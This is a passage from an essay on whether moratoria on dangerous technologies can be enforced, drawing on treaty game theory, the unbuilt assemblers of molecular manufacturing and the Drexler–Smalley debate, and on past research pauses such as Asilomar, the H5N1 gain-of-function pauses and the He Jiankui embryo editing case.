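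On this view, a treaty matters to the extent that it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent that agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a time. The threat of two periods without an agreement is enough to support a 5 per cent reduction. Even the threat of abandoning it forever can support a reduction of only about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the reductions get larger. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that a country that cheats must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains by cheating.

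Some of the history fits. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, let each side increase its long-range missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent, which was close to what both were planning. When governments agreed to lower more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for an offender to block sanctions. The 1987 missile treaty is a harder case, because it abolished a class of weapons without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues admitted this but thought the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody could say what it would have built without the treaty.

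Their account of the Washington naval treaty is less optimistic than Coe and Vaynman's. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for an aircraft carrier converted from a battle cruiser, but two American carriers came out nearer 36,000, and Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. Spies could count ships but could not easily determine their tonnage. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics prevented an effective response to the others they knew of or suspected. The strategist Fred Iklé had written about the problem of responding to detected violations in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

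American governments may still have the same weakness. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research organisation critical of arms control, wrote that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Other specialists would put this less strongly, but deterrence weakens if a country considering cheating merely believes such reluctance is likely. In the first worked example, that belief meant that deterring cheating required a 77 per cent chance of detection, up from 25 per cent.

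A narrow ban on foraging replicators would have been easy to follow. Hardly anyone wanted to build such a machine, so a small penalty might have been enough to deter most countries, and years of perfect compliance would have proved very little. The ban might still have been worth having as a precaution that required little sacrifice. The relinquishment Joy proposed in 2000 would have been one of the most demanding agreements in history, but his article included no penalties.

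### Treaties without police

No court or police force can reliably compel a government to keep a treaty. The economist Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concluded that such a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each country must prefer joining to staying out, and complying to cheating. When one cheats, the others must also find it in their own interest to punish it, because a threat that would hurt the punisher more than letting the matter pass is easy to ignore.

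A halt is harder to make credible when more countries must take part. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Regional agreements tend to do better, partly because neighbours deal with one another often and can respond in kind to both help and harm. A worldwide halt to assembler research would have needed support from about 190 countries, or at least from all those with capable chemists.

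A halt would also have depended more on full compliance than an agreement on pollution does. The air gets cleaner even if only 180 of 190 countries cut their emissions, but the restraint of 189 countries may achieve nothing if the other one builds a runaway replicator.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) judges a climate agreement by whether it can attract members, make them comply and require large cuts in emissions, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol failed this test. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 it was about 30 per cent above its target and its government had given up trying to meet it. An earlier climate convention had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

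For comparison, Barrett described a trade dispute in which a threat of retaliation worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. Its rules then allowed the European Union to impose tariffs of its own, and the EU chose American products such as Florida oranges, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might be decisive. The Americans knew that the EU had an interest in carrying out its threat, and President Bush removed the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

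A large market could have enforced ETC Group's moratorium in much the same way, by refusing to import cosmetics that contained untested nanoparticles. The threat would have been believable because carrying it out would have protected the market's own shoppers, and protected its manufacturers from unfair competition. Exporters might have challenged the refusal under trade rules, but many would have found testing cheaper. Barrett also noted that once enough countries join an agreement with trade sanctions against outsiders, the rest have a reason to join.

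It is hard to think of a believable punishment for a country close to building assemblers. Trade sanctions take years to work, and an attack on a nuclear power could do the attackers more harm than they hoped to prevent. If its programme succeeded, the country might become too strong for anyone to punish.

### Greed and fear

So far the argument has assumed that each country would cheat if it could get away with it. Some races are like that. In others, each side would be glad to stop if it were sure that the other had stopped too. Barrett calls the first kind a prisoners' dilemma and warns against confusing it with a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the others do. Invented scores for one country show the difference, with higher numbers better:

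| Outcome for the country | Race for a prize | Race out of fear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both countries stop | 3 | 3 |
| It builds and the other stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both countries build | 1 | 1 |
| It stops and the other builds | 0 | 0 |

In the race for a prize, the country scores higher by building whether or not the other does, so only a penalty can hold it to a promise to stop. In the race out of fear, it prefers to stop as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to stop, so it needs reassurance rather than a penalty. If stopping while the other built scored −8 instead of 0, the country would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other would stop, and two countries that both wanted to stop might easily go on building.

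Joy thought assemblers would be as easy to copy as germ weapons. If so, the great powers were racing out of fear, and open laboratories might have done more good than sanctions. Drexler expected the first country with assemblers to gain an overwhelming advantage, in which case the powers were racing to gain it. Nobody could tell in 2000 who was right, because that depended on how quickly a rival could copy an assembler and whether it would have time to use the copy.

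### How the proposals compare

The table rates each proposal, mostly in its first published form, on the four parts of credible enforcement. Howard's row covers Version B, his total ban, because Version A had no central inspectorate. ETC Group's row covers its first demand, a halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be a mistake, because even certain detection deters nobody if no penalty follows.

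| Proposal | Definable line | Timely detection | Sufficient penalty | Willing enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | **None.** He did not say which research should stop. | **Weak.** He wanted verification on a vast scale and relied partly on whistleblowers. | **None** in 2000. He later suggested compulsory insurance. | **None.** He named no body to enforce the halt. |
| Freitas | **Strong.** It covered non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. | **Weak.** Satellites might spot escaped replicators but not a laboratory experiment. | **None** in 2000. By 2006 he wanted legal and economic sanctions. | **Weak.** He later looked to national and international authorities but gave no details. |
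| Howard | **Weak.** The ban could have covered much of ordinary chemistry. | **Partial.** Inspectors could demand access, but he left the details unwritten. | **Weak.** The Security Council could act, but the draft set no penalty. | **Weak.** Permanent members could veto action against themselves. |
| ETC Group | **Partial.** It did not define "new", though regulators could have set a size limit. | **Strong** for goods on sale, which a laboratory could test. | **Partial.** It named none, but existing laws allowed recalls and fines. | **Weak.** Governments had regulators but did not want a halt. |

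## Why was molecular manufacturing not built, if nobody banned it?

No government adopted any of these proposals, yet forty years after *Engines of Creation* nobody has built an assembler. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports an estimate by Robert Freitas and the engineer J. Storrs Hall that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every factory, road, vehicle and building in the United States in a week. If they were even roughly right, companies and governments had an enormous incentive to develop it. Some critics think the chemistry does not allow assemblers, or makes them far harder to build than Drexler claimed. Supporters tend to blame the lack of progress on the people who controlled research money, or on scientists' fear of being associated with gray goo.

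### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckyballs, gave his view in September 2001. According to the subtitle of his article, Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), the simple answer to how soon Drexler's robots would appear was "never". Smalley first calculated how slowly a single assembler would work. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need

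6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years.

Assemblers would have to make copies of themselves before they could make anything else in useful amounts. Smalley thought two problems ruled this out. In an ordinary chemical reaction, he wrote, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. A machine would need a separate "finger" to control each atom, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place.

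Freitas and Ralph Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. The physicists Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a needle fine enough to image and move single atoms. Ordinary chemistry could also make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and a machine could then assemble them without handling individual atoms. Stickiness would make some reactions fail, but an engineer needs only a set of reactions that work. The ribosome builds proteins and has neither problem.

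In December 2003 the American Chemical Society's news magazine published four letters between Drexler and Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler opened by complaining that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. He said his devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, and that he had never wanted fingers that hold individual atoms.

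Smalley welcomed this as a concession and extended his objection to molecules, which contain several atoms that must all be controlled during a reaction. He accepted that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do such precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that water-based machinery cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that worked without water, saying that chemists had missed it for centuries if it existed.

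Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. In a nanofactory, conveyors would bring two chosen molecules together at a chosen spot and angle, where they would collide more than a trillion times a second until they reacted. Most unwanted reactions would not happen because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a pair still gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the position, the molecules or the intended product.

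Smalley made his best argument in his last letter, which was otherwise scornful. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, though usually not the desired one. A reaction has to follow a particular path as many atoms shift at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He had seen no convincing evidence that an arm could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

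Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis needs water was much weaker. Drexler pointed out that manufacturers already grow diamond films and semiconductors from vapour. In a letter the following June, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse this claim. Neither man could settle the better question of how long the list was. Drexler had calculations and a handful of microscope experiments, while a working factory would need many reactions that fit together, each performed billions of times with almost no mistakes.

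The ribosome shows that molecular machines can exist, but it proves less than Drexler's side suggested. It is soft and depends on the constant jostling of water molecules around it. Drexler planned to use soft machines like this to build hard ones, with gears and bearings of diamond-like material. The physicist Richard Jones told GiveWell that he doubted anyone could do this. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thought molecular manufacturing might work with only a limited range of materials.

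### What the National Research Council found

The 2003 law that funded American nanotechnology also ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. An earlier version of the bill had asked about molecular manufacturing instead. The new question was easy to answer, because industry already used self-assembly to make membranes and medical sensors. *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 report, answered yes, then went beyond the question to examine molecular manufacturing as well.

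Self-assembly alone would not be enough for molecular manufacturing. Each part that joins the structure has a small chance of joining it wrongly, and simple self-assembly cannot correct the mistake. If that chance is one in a million, a product with a million parts comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). With ten million parts, the figure is about 0.005 per cent. A factory could check its parts and discard bad ones, and Drexler planned to include spares so that a product would survive some faults. He would have needed many spares, because a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and even one mistake in every 10¹⁵ placements would leave 50 billion mistakes.

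The committee found no law of physics that forbade such factories and identified no error in Drexler's calculations. But it thought nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. The tools needed to build the first parts did not exist, and engineers could not learn how to make a structure from a computer model showing that it would be stable. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the key ideas.

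It also described the work as outside both mainstream science, which seeks new knowledge, and mainstream engineering, which designs things people can build fairly soon. That finding gives a funding agency little reason to start a large programme, and it gives even less support to Smalley's claim of "never".

### Where the money went

Drexler did more than anyone to make nanotechnology famous in the 1980s. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes how Drexler testified in 1992 to a Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore, who was enthusiastic. McCray, a historian, thinks Drexler and his supporters brought the subject to politicians' attention, which prepared the way for government funding. But the funding went to more conventional research that the engineer Mihail Roco began campaigning for in the mid-1990s.

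The National Nanotechnology Initiative defined its subject mainly by size, although one of its earlier planning documents had called working "atom by atom" to build large structures the essence of nanotechnology. A chemist who made fine powders for coatings could therefore apply for the same money as someone trying to build a molecular machine. The chemist probably had the stronger application, since she already had a laboratory and could promise results within a three-year grant. Drexler was proposing a long, coordinated engineering project whose parts might be useless until they worked together.

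Hall thinks established researchers pushed the original idea out. He calls this the "Machiavelli Effect", after Machiavelli's remark that a reformer makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old system. Works in Progress summarises Hall as saying that researchers working on powders and nanotubes rushed to have their products labelled as nanotechnology once the government started handing out money. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, had made a similar complaint about a funding coalition that used the appeal of molecular machines to promote unrelated work. The New Atlantis (2004), which was sympathetic to Drexler, reported that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, while the industry's lobbyists had much more modest aims.

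The spending supports part of this account. The New Atlantis later wrote that no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments the National Research Council had recommended. In 2015 GiveWell still found no focused programme, though Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would expand the field significantly. That is $15 million a year, about 1 per cent of what the American government was then spending on nanotechnology.

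But competition for funds cannot have been the original cause of scientists' contempt for Drexler, though it may have made that contempt more useful to those who felt it. Other scientists already scorned him by 1991, nine years before the initiative began, and one critic had compared his following to a religion. Whole Earth Review (1990) found that a chip-making specialist, a chemist and Drexler each meant something different by "nanotechnology", so established researchers did not take a word that everyone had used in his sense.

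Hall's explanation also has to account for everyone outside the American grant system. Any of the other governments with nanotechnology programmes could have paid for the experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology?* asked why supporters could fund a Singularity University to teach people about the technology's possible results, but not tests of whether it worked. Moriarty had won a grant for such tests. At least one company also tried with private money. Zyvex was founded in Texas in 1997 to build Drexler's assembler, but ended up selling nanotube materials and laboratory instruments, which suggests that the engineering was a serious obstacle even for people who believed in the goal.

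### Fear of gray goo

Smalley openly worried about public opinion. According to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" while defending the government's programme in an official American report on the social effects of nanotechnology. In his final letter to Drexler, he described a talk to about 700 Houston schoolchildren. Of the thirty essays he had read beforehand, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote.

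The Foresight Institute, an interested party, claimed that Smalley had dismissed molecular manufacturing because Joy's article threatened research funds. His letters show that he did connect the two, but not that he doubted his chemical argument. He may have sincerely believed that the machines were impossible and also been glad to tell the public so.

Fear probably made it harder for young chemists to work on assemblers without harming their careers. If so, Joy and the campaigners may have scared researchers away from the work, even though they never obtained a halt. The evidence is thin, because hardly anyone records the grant applications that scientists decide not to write. Fear of gray goo also cannot explain the hostility of 1991, when few people outside the field had heard of the idea.

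The difficulty of the science seems the best explanation for why nobody has a nanofactory, though money and reputation better explain why so few people found out how difficult it was. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle believed that budgets mattered much more than technical obstacles, and they used a rough historical comparison to suggest that the first assembler or nanofactory would be built between 2015 and 2019. None was. Drexler and Chris Phoenix told GiveWell that a decade might be enough, but only with substantial investment and agreement on a method. Neither condition was met, so their forecast remains untested.

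### Atomically precise work in the 2020s

Researchers can now place atoms more reliably, though only in tiny numbers. In the method that has produced the most useful devices, they cover a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a microscope needle and let other atoms settle in the gaps. The National Research Council had described an early experiment of this kind, in which an Australian team building a quantum computer put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a small quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms. Drexler's proposed devices would each make more than a million placements a second.

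*Inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy for atomically precise fabrication*, a 2025 preprint by Eduardo Barrera and colleagues, including Freitas, bears more directly on the argument with Smalley. In ordinary microscopes of this type, researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the needle's point are arranged, so they cannot control a reaction there precisely. Barrera's team put specially designed molecules on a silicon surface and used them to image the needle. They then brought the needle close enough for a molecule to pull a hydrogen atom off it, and could repeat the reaction. The experiment adds an entry to Smalley's short list and uses no water, but it demonstrates only one kind of reaction and is still far from a machine that builds another machine.

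Progress on the soft route has been faster. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers start by designing proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing them by computer. However, most protein designers want to make medicines and industrial enzymes, and have no need to continue towards nanofactories.

### Does whatever can be built get built?

Joy's critics often assumed that somebody would develop assemblers sooner or later. Nick Bostrom stated this idea more precisely in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease.

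The conjecture is weaker than it seems. It covers only possible technologies, so it could still be true if Smalley was right. It concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so it could also be true if engineers found another way to make goods cheaply and precisely. It gives no date, and Bostrom acknowledged that it might be false, for instance because a technology was too difficult to produce with any amount of effort, or because people never chose to develop it even though science continued.

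Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on restraint too easily. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) responds to the view that any attempt to slow AI is futile by listing valuable technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all. One example is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s because some children in an early trial had developed rheumatic fever. But twenty years after regulators lifted the rule, nobody had licensed a vaccine, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the rule and how much from the biology.

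AI Impacts later studied what it called resisted technological temptations, where people held back from using a technology despite a strong incentive to use it. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for such trials in 2020, but vaccine makers waited for their subjects to catch COVID-19 naturally. Challenge trials are a better example than the streptococcus vaccine, because doctors already knew how to run them for other diseases. Nuclear power is a more mixed example. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors, partly because of cost, while France built dozens.

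The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people assume. His cases include governments that began nuclear weapons programmes and then gave them up. One reason people overlook restraint is that museums and textbooks cover the technologies that somebody built. Suppose inventors seriously consider 100 technologies, and people build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember all 60 that were built but only five of those abandoned, they will conclude that 92 per cent (60 out of 65) were built, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

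The selection can also work the other way. A researcher looking for restraint may count projects that failed because they were too expensive or did not work. A case counts as restraint only if the technology was feasible and worth having, and somebody held back for another reason. Historians can often establish this when one country used a technology and another refused it, but it is much harder when nobody built it.

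The conjecture has no deadline, so its defenders can describe any unbuilt technology as merely late, and no example from history can refute it. This also makes it a poor argument against a moratorium, because someone who wants a few decades to prepare defences, as Drexler did, can accept that assemblers will eventually be built and still want to delay them.

Molecular manufacturing is a doubtful example of restraint. Nobody knows whether it is feasible, and most of those who ignored it did so because they thought it was not, or because they had better uses for their time. We cannot tell from this case whether a ban would have worked, because no laboratory ever had to obey one.

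The neglect of molecular manufacturing counts against the belief that a large promised advantage is enough to start a race. Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament, yet for decades the major powers left it to a few small groups without apparent alarm. Governments race for what they believe they can get, and their disbelief slowed this work without inspectors or penalties. But disbelief would give no protection after a convincing demonstration, when the advantage would look real and any agreement to stop would have to be negotiated in a hurry.

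## When have scientists stopped their own research?

Unlike the researchers who neglected molecular manufacturing, biologists have several times put off experiments they were able and eager to do. These experiments involved gene splicing, dangerous flu viruses and the editing of human embryos. Some biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knows how to make.

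### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of his plan was to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health.

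Two years later, a new enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms, and the product became known as recombinant DNA. In June 1973, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other researchers were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria, for the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

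In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself. The eleven signatories did not ask anyone to stop putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but they warned that such work "should not be undertaken lightly".

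The 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. That condition was vague, but the letter proposing the halt also called for an international meeting in early 1975, where scientists could decide whether to resume. Freitas proposed no such meeting when he called for a moratorium on foraging replicators in 2000.

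About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the halt to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning a large majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, another signatory.

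*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the halt with four levels of containment. Precautions would range from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind air locks and showering on the way out at the highest. Some experiments would still have to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

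The original halt had lasted seven months. The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

### Why biologists complied

The 1974 letter included no penalties, and many scientists disliked it. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid expert, called it pompous, partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it seem to ban his own research. Yet *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) states that scientists universally observed the halt. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

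The field was small, and its members depended on one another for materials. In 1971, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, withheld samples of a hybrid virus because he wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions. Watson, then the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were several ways to force him to share them. Lewis sent the samples a month later, but NIH eventually adopted the kind of agreement he wanted. A researcher who ignored the 1974 letter would have needed help from people like Lewis, and then a journal to publish the results.

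Funding played a larger part in enforcement after the halt ended. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, writes that the later guidelines were compulsory for anyone with an NIH grant, and that NIH paid for most of the research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant-DNA treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants. The guidelines did not bind companies, but Grace found that companies apparently always followed them. Companies had more money for safety equipment than universities did, and good reason to avoid a scandal.

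Scientists also wanted to keep the government from writing the rules. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened the Asilomar participants on the third evening by explaining who might sue them after an accident. Their worry about government rules was reasonable. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, later imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board of mostly nonscientists.

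A common pause also did little harm to anyone's career. Molecular biologists compete to publish first, so a laboratory that stops alone may lose a discovery to a rival. If everyone stops for seven months, they can restart in roughly the same order. As in the race out of fear described earlier, each side will stop if it expects the other to. A longer halt would have given a hidden project more time to get ahead. In 1977, when teams were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones.

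It is unclear how much the episode proves. Grace reports that the organisers kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it, which is the kind of easy promise that Downs and his colleagues warned against. The danger also turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. If the early results had shown that one common technique caused cancer, biologists would have faced a much harder choice. Some might have reacted as Francis Black of Yale did at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973. He argued, as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research, and that scientists who believed in the goal should accept some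 risk.

Scientists were also poor judges of the risks of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues tended to think other people's experiments might be dangerous but their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if the experiment had been his.

### Flu viruses and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave the crucial details out of the teams' papers.

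On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended the pause, then ended it in January 2013 for countries that had decided how to regulate the work. Researchers with US funding had to wait for new US rules, which came the following month.

Both leaders had finished their main experiments before the pause and published the results in full during it, after the advisers changed their minds, so they gave up only some follow-up work. They and their colleagues also decided for themselves when the pause had achieved its purpose. Governments had the chance to write rules in the meantime, but the signatories had not promised to wait for proof that the experiments were safe.

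The next halt came from the people who paid for the work. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of experiments to create potential pandemic viruses in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with an estimate of less than once in 33 billion years. Even against the lower end of their range, the two sides differed by a factor of more than three million:

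33,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3,300,000.

They disagreed about how often workers become infected, how well a laboratory strain would spread among people, and how relevant past accidents were to a modern, well-equipped laboratory. An outsider could not easily have judged who was right, and Fouchier had an obvious interest in the answer.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS. The pause continued to apply to the other eleven until December 2017, when the health department introduced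 a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

This pause was easier to enforce than the voluntary one because officials could withhold grants. But they had to predict what a virus would do before anyone made it. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered a project run by EcoHealth Alliance, an American charity working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that it did not, on condition that the group stop and report at once if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH relied on the researchers to tell it if this happened. In 2021 NIH said that infected mice had become sicker than expected in one experiment and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. The charity disputed this.

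American policy changed again on 5 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace a broader review policy that was due to take effect the next day. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and required agencies to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH then asked scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The new policy was due within 120 days, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

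The order therefore created a moratorium whose end depended on officials finishing a document. Like every funding pause, it did not stop companies or foundations from paying for experiments with their own money, and it could only ask officials to propose ways of governing such work.

### Edited embryos

In 2004 Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle arguments about changing the genes of future generations. Most participants at Asilomar in 1975 wanted the science to continue and needed to agree on how. Disputes over embryos also involved religion, ethics and commercial interests, and he thought they would end bitterly.

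Berg nonetheless tried in 2015, after CRISPR, a molecular tool that can cut DNA at a chosen place, had made editing an embryo much easier. Changes made early enough would pass to the resulting child's descendants. In March he joined the biologist David Baltimore and others in strongly discouraging any attempt to produce a child from an edited embryo. *Trust in Science* notes that some of the scientists calling for restraint had also led the effort in the 1970s, and that they referred directly to Asilomar.

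That December an international summit in Washington, organised by the American, British and Chinese academies, declared it "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. The line between the two was clear, since a doctor could hardly transfer an edited embryo to a woman's womb by mistake. But the academies had no power to punish anyone, and the summit did not specify how to test for broad agreement or who would decide whether it had been reached.

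In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. Doctors already had simple ways of preventing infection during conception, so the girls had little to gain. He's changes did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew what other effects the edits might have. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

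He had told several American researchers about his plans, and at least one learned of the pregnancy months before the birth. Some told him they disapproved, but none made the plan public. Joy had hoped that scientists would report one another, but these researchers seem either not to have known whom to tell or to have thought that reporting was someone else's job.

The formula for deterrence needs a slight change to fit He's decision. He wanted credit for the work and had prepared videos to announce it, so he was not hoping to avoid detection for ever. But he misjudged what he would lose. He appears to have expected a controversy followed by acceptance, as had happened with the first test-tube baby in 1978. Instead, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about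 $430,000. China had guidelines against what he did, but it did not make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime until 2021.

In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, in calling for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Countries would pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its own society broadly agreed. NIH supported the call. Other prominent scientists, including Baltimore, thought a moratorium too rigid and preferred to write detailed standards. No treaty followed, but a survey published in 2020 by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries already prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five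 of them with exceptions.

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called the work premature. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on such editing. Most of their members treat patients in ways that don't affect future children, and a scandal over embryos could damage them as well.

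Several new American companies have different interests. Manhattan Genomics was founded to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. In 2025, Preventive announced about $30 million to study whether this can be done safely, and it says it will not proceed unless the research shows that it can. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, but the ban lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Such companies do not depend on NIH grants and could look for a more permissive country. If parents will pay for healthier or taller children, a company may gain far more than a scientist would from publishing first.

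### Mirror life

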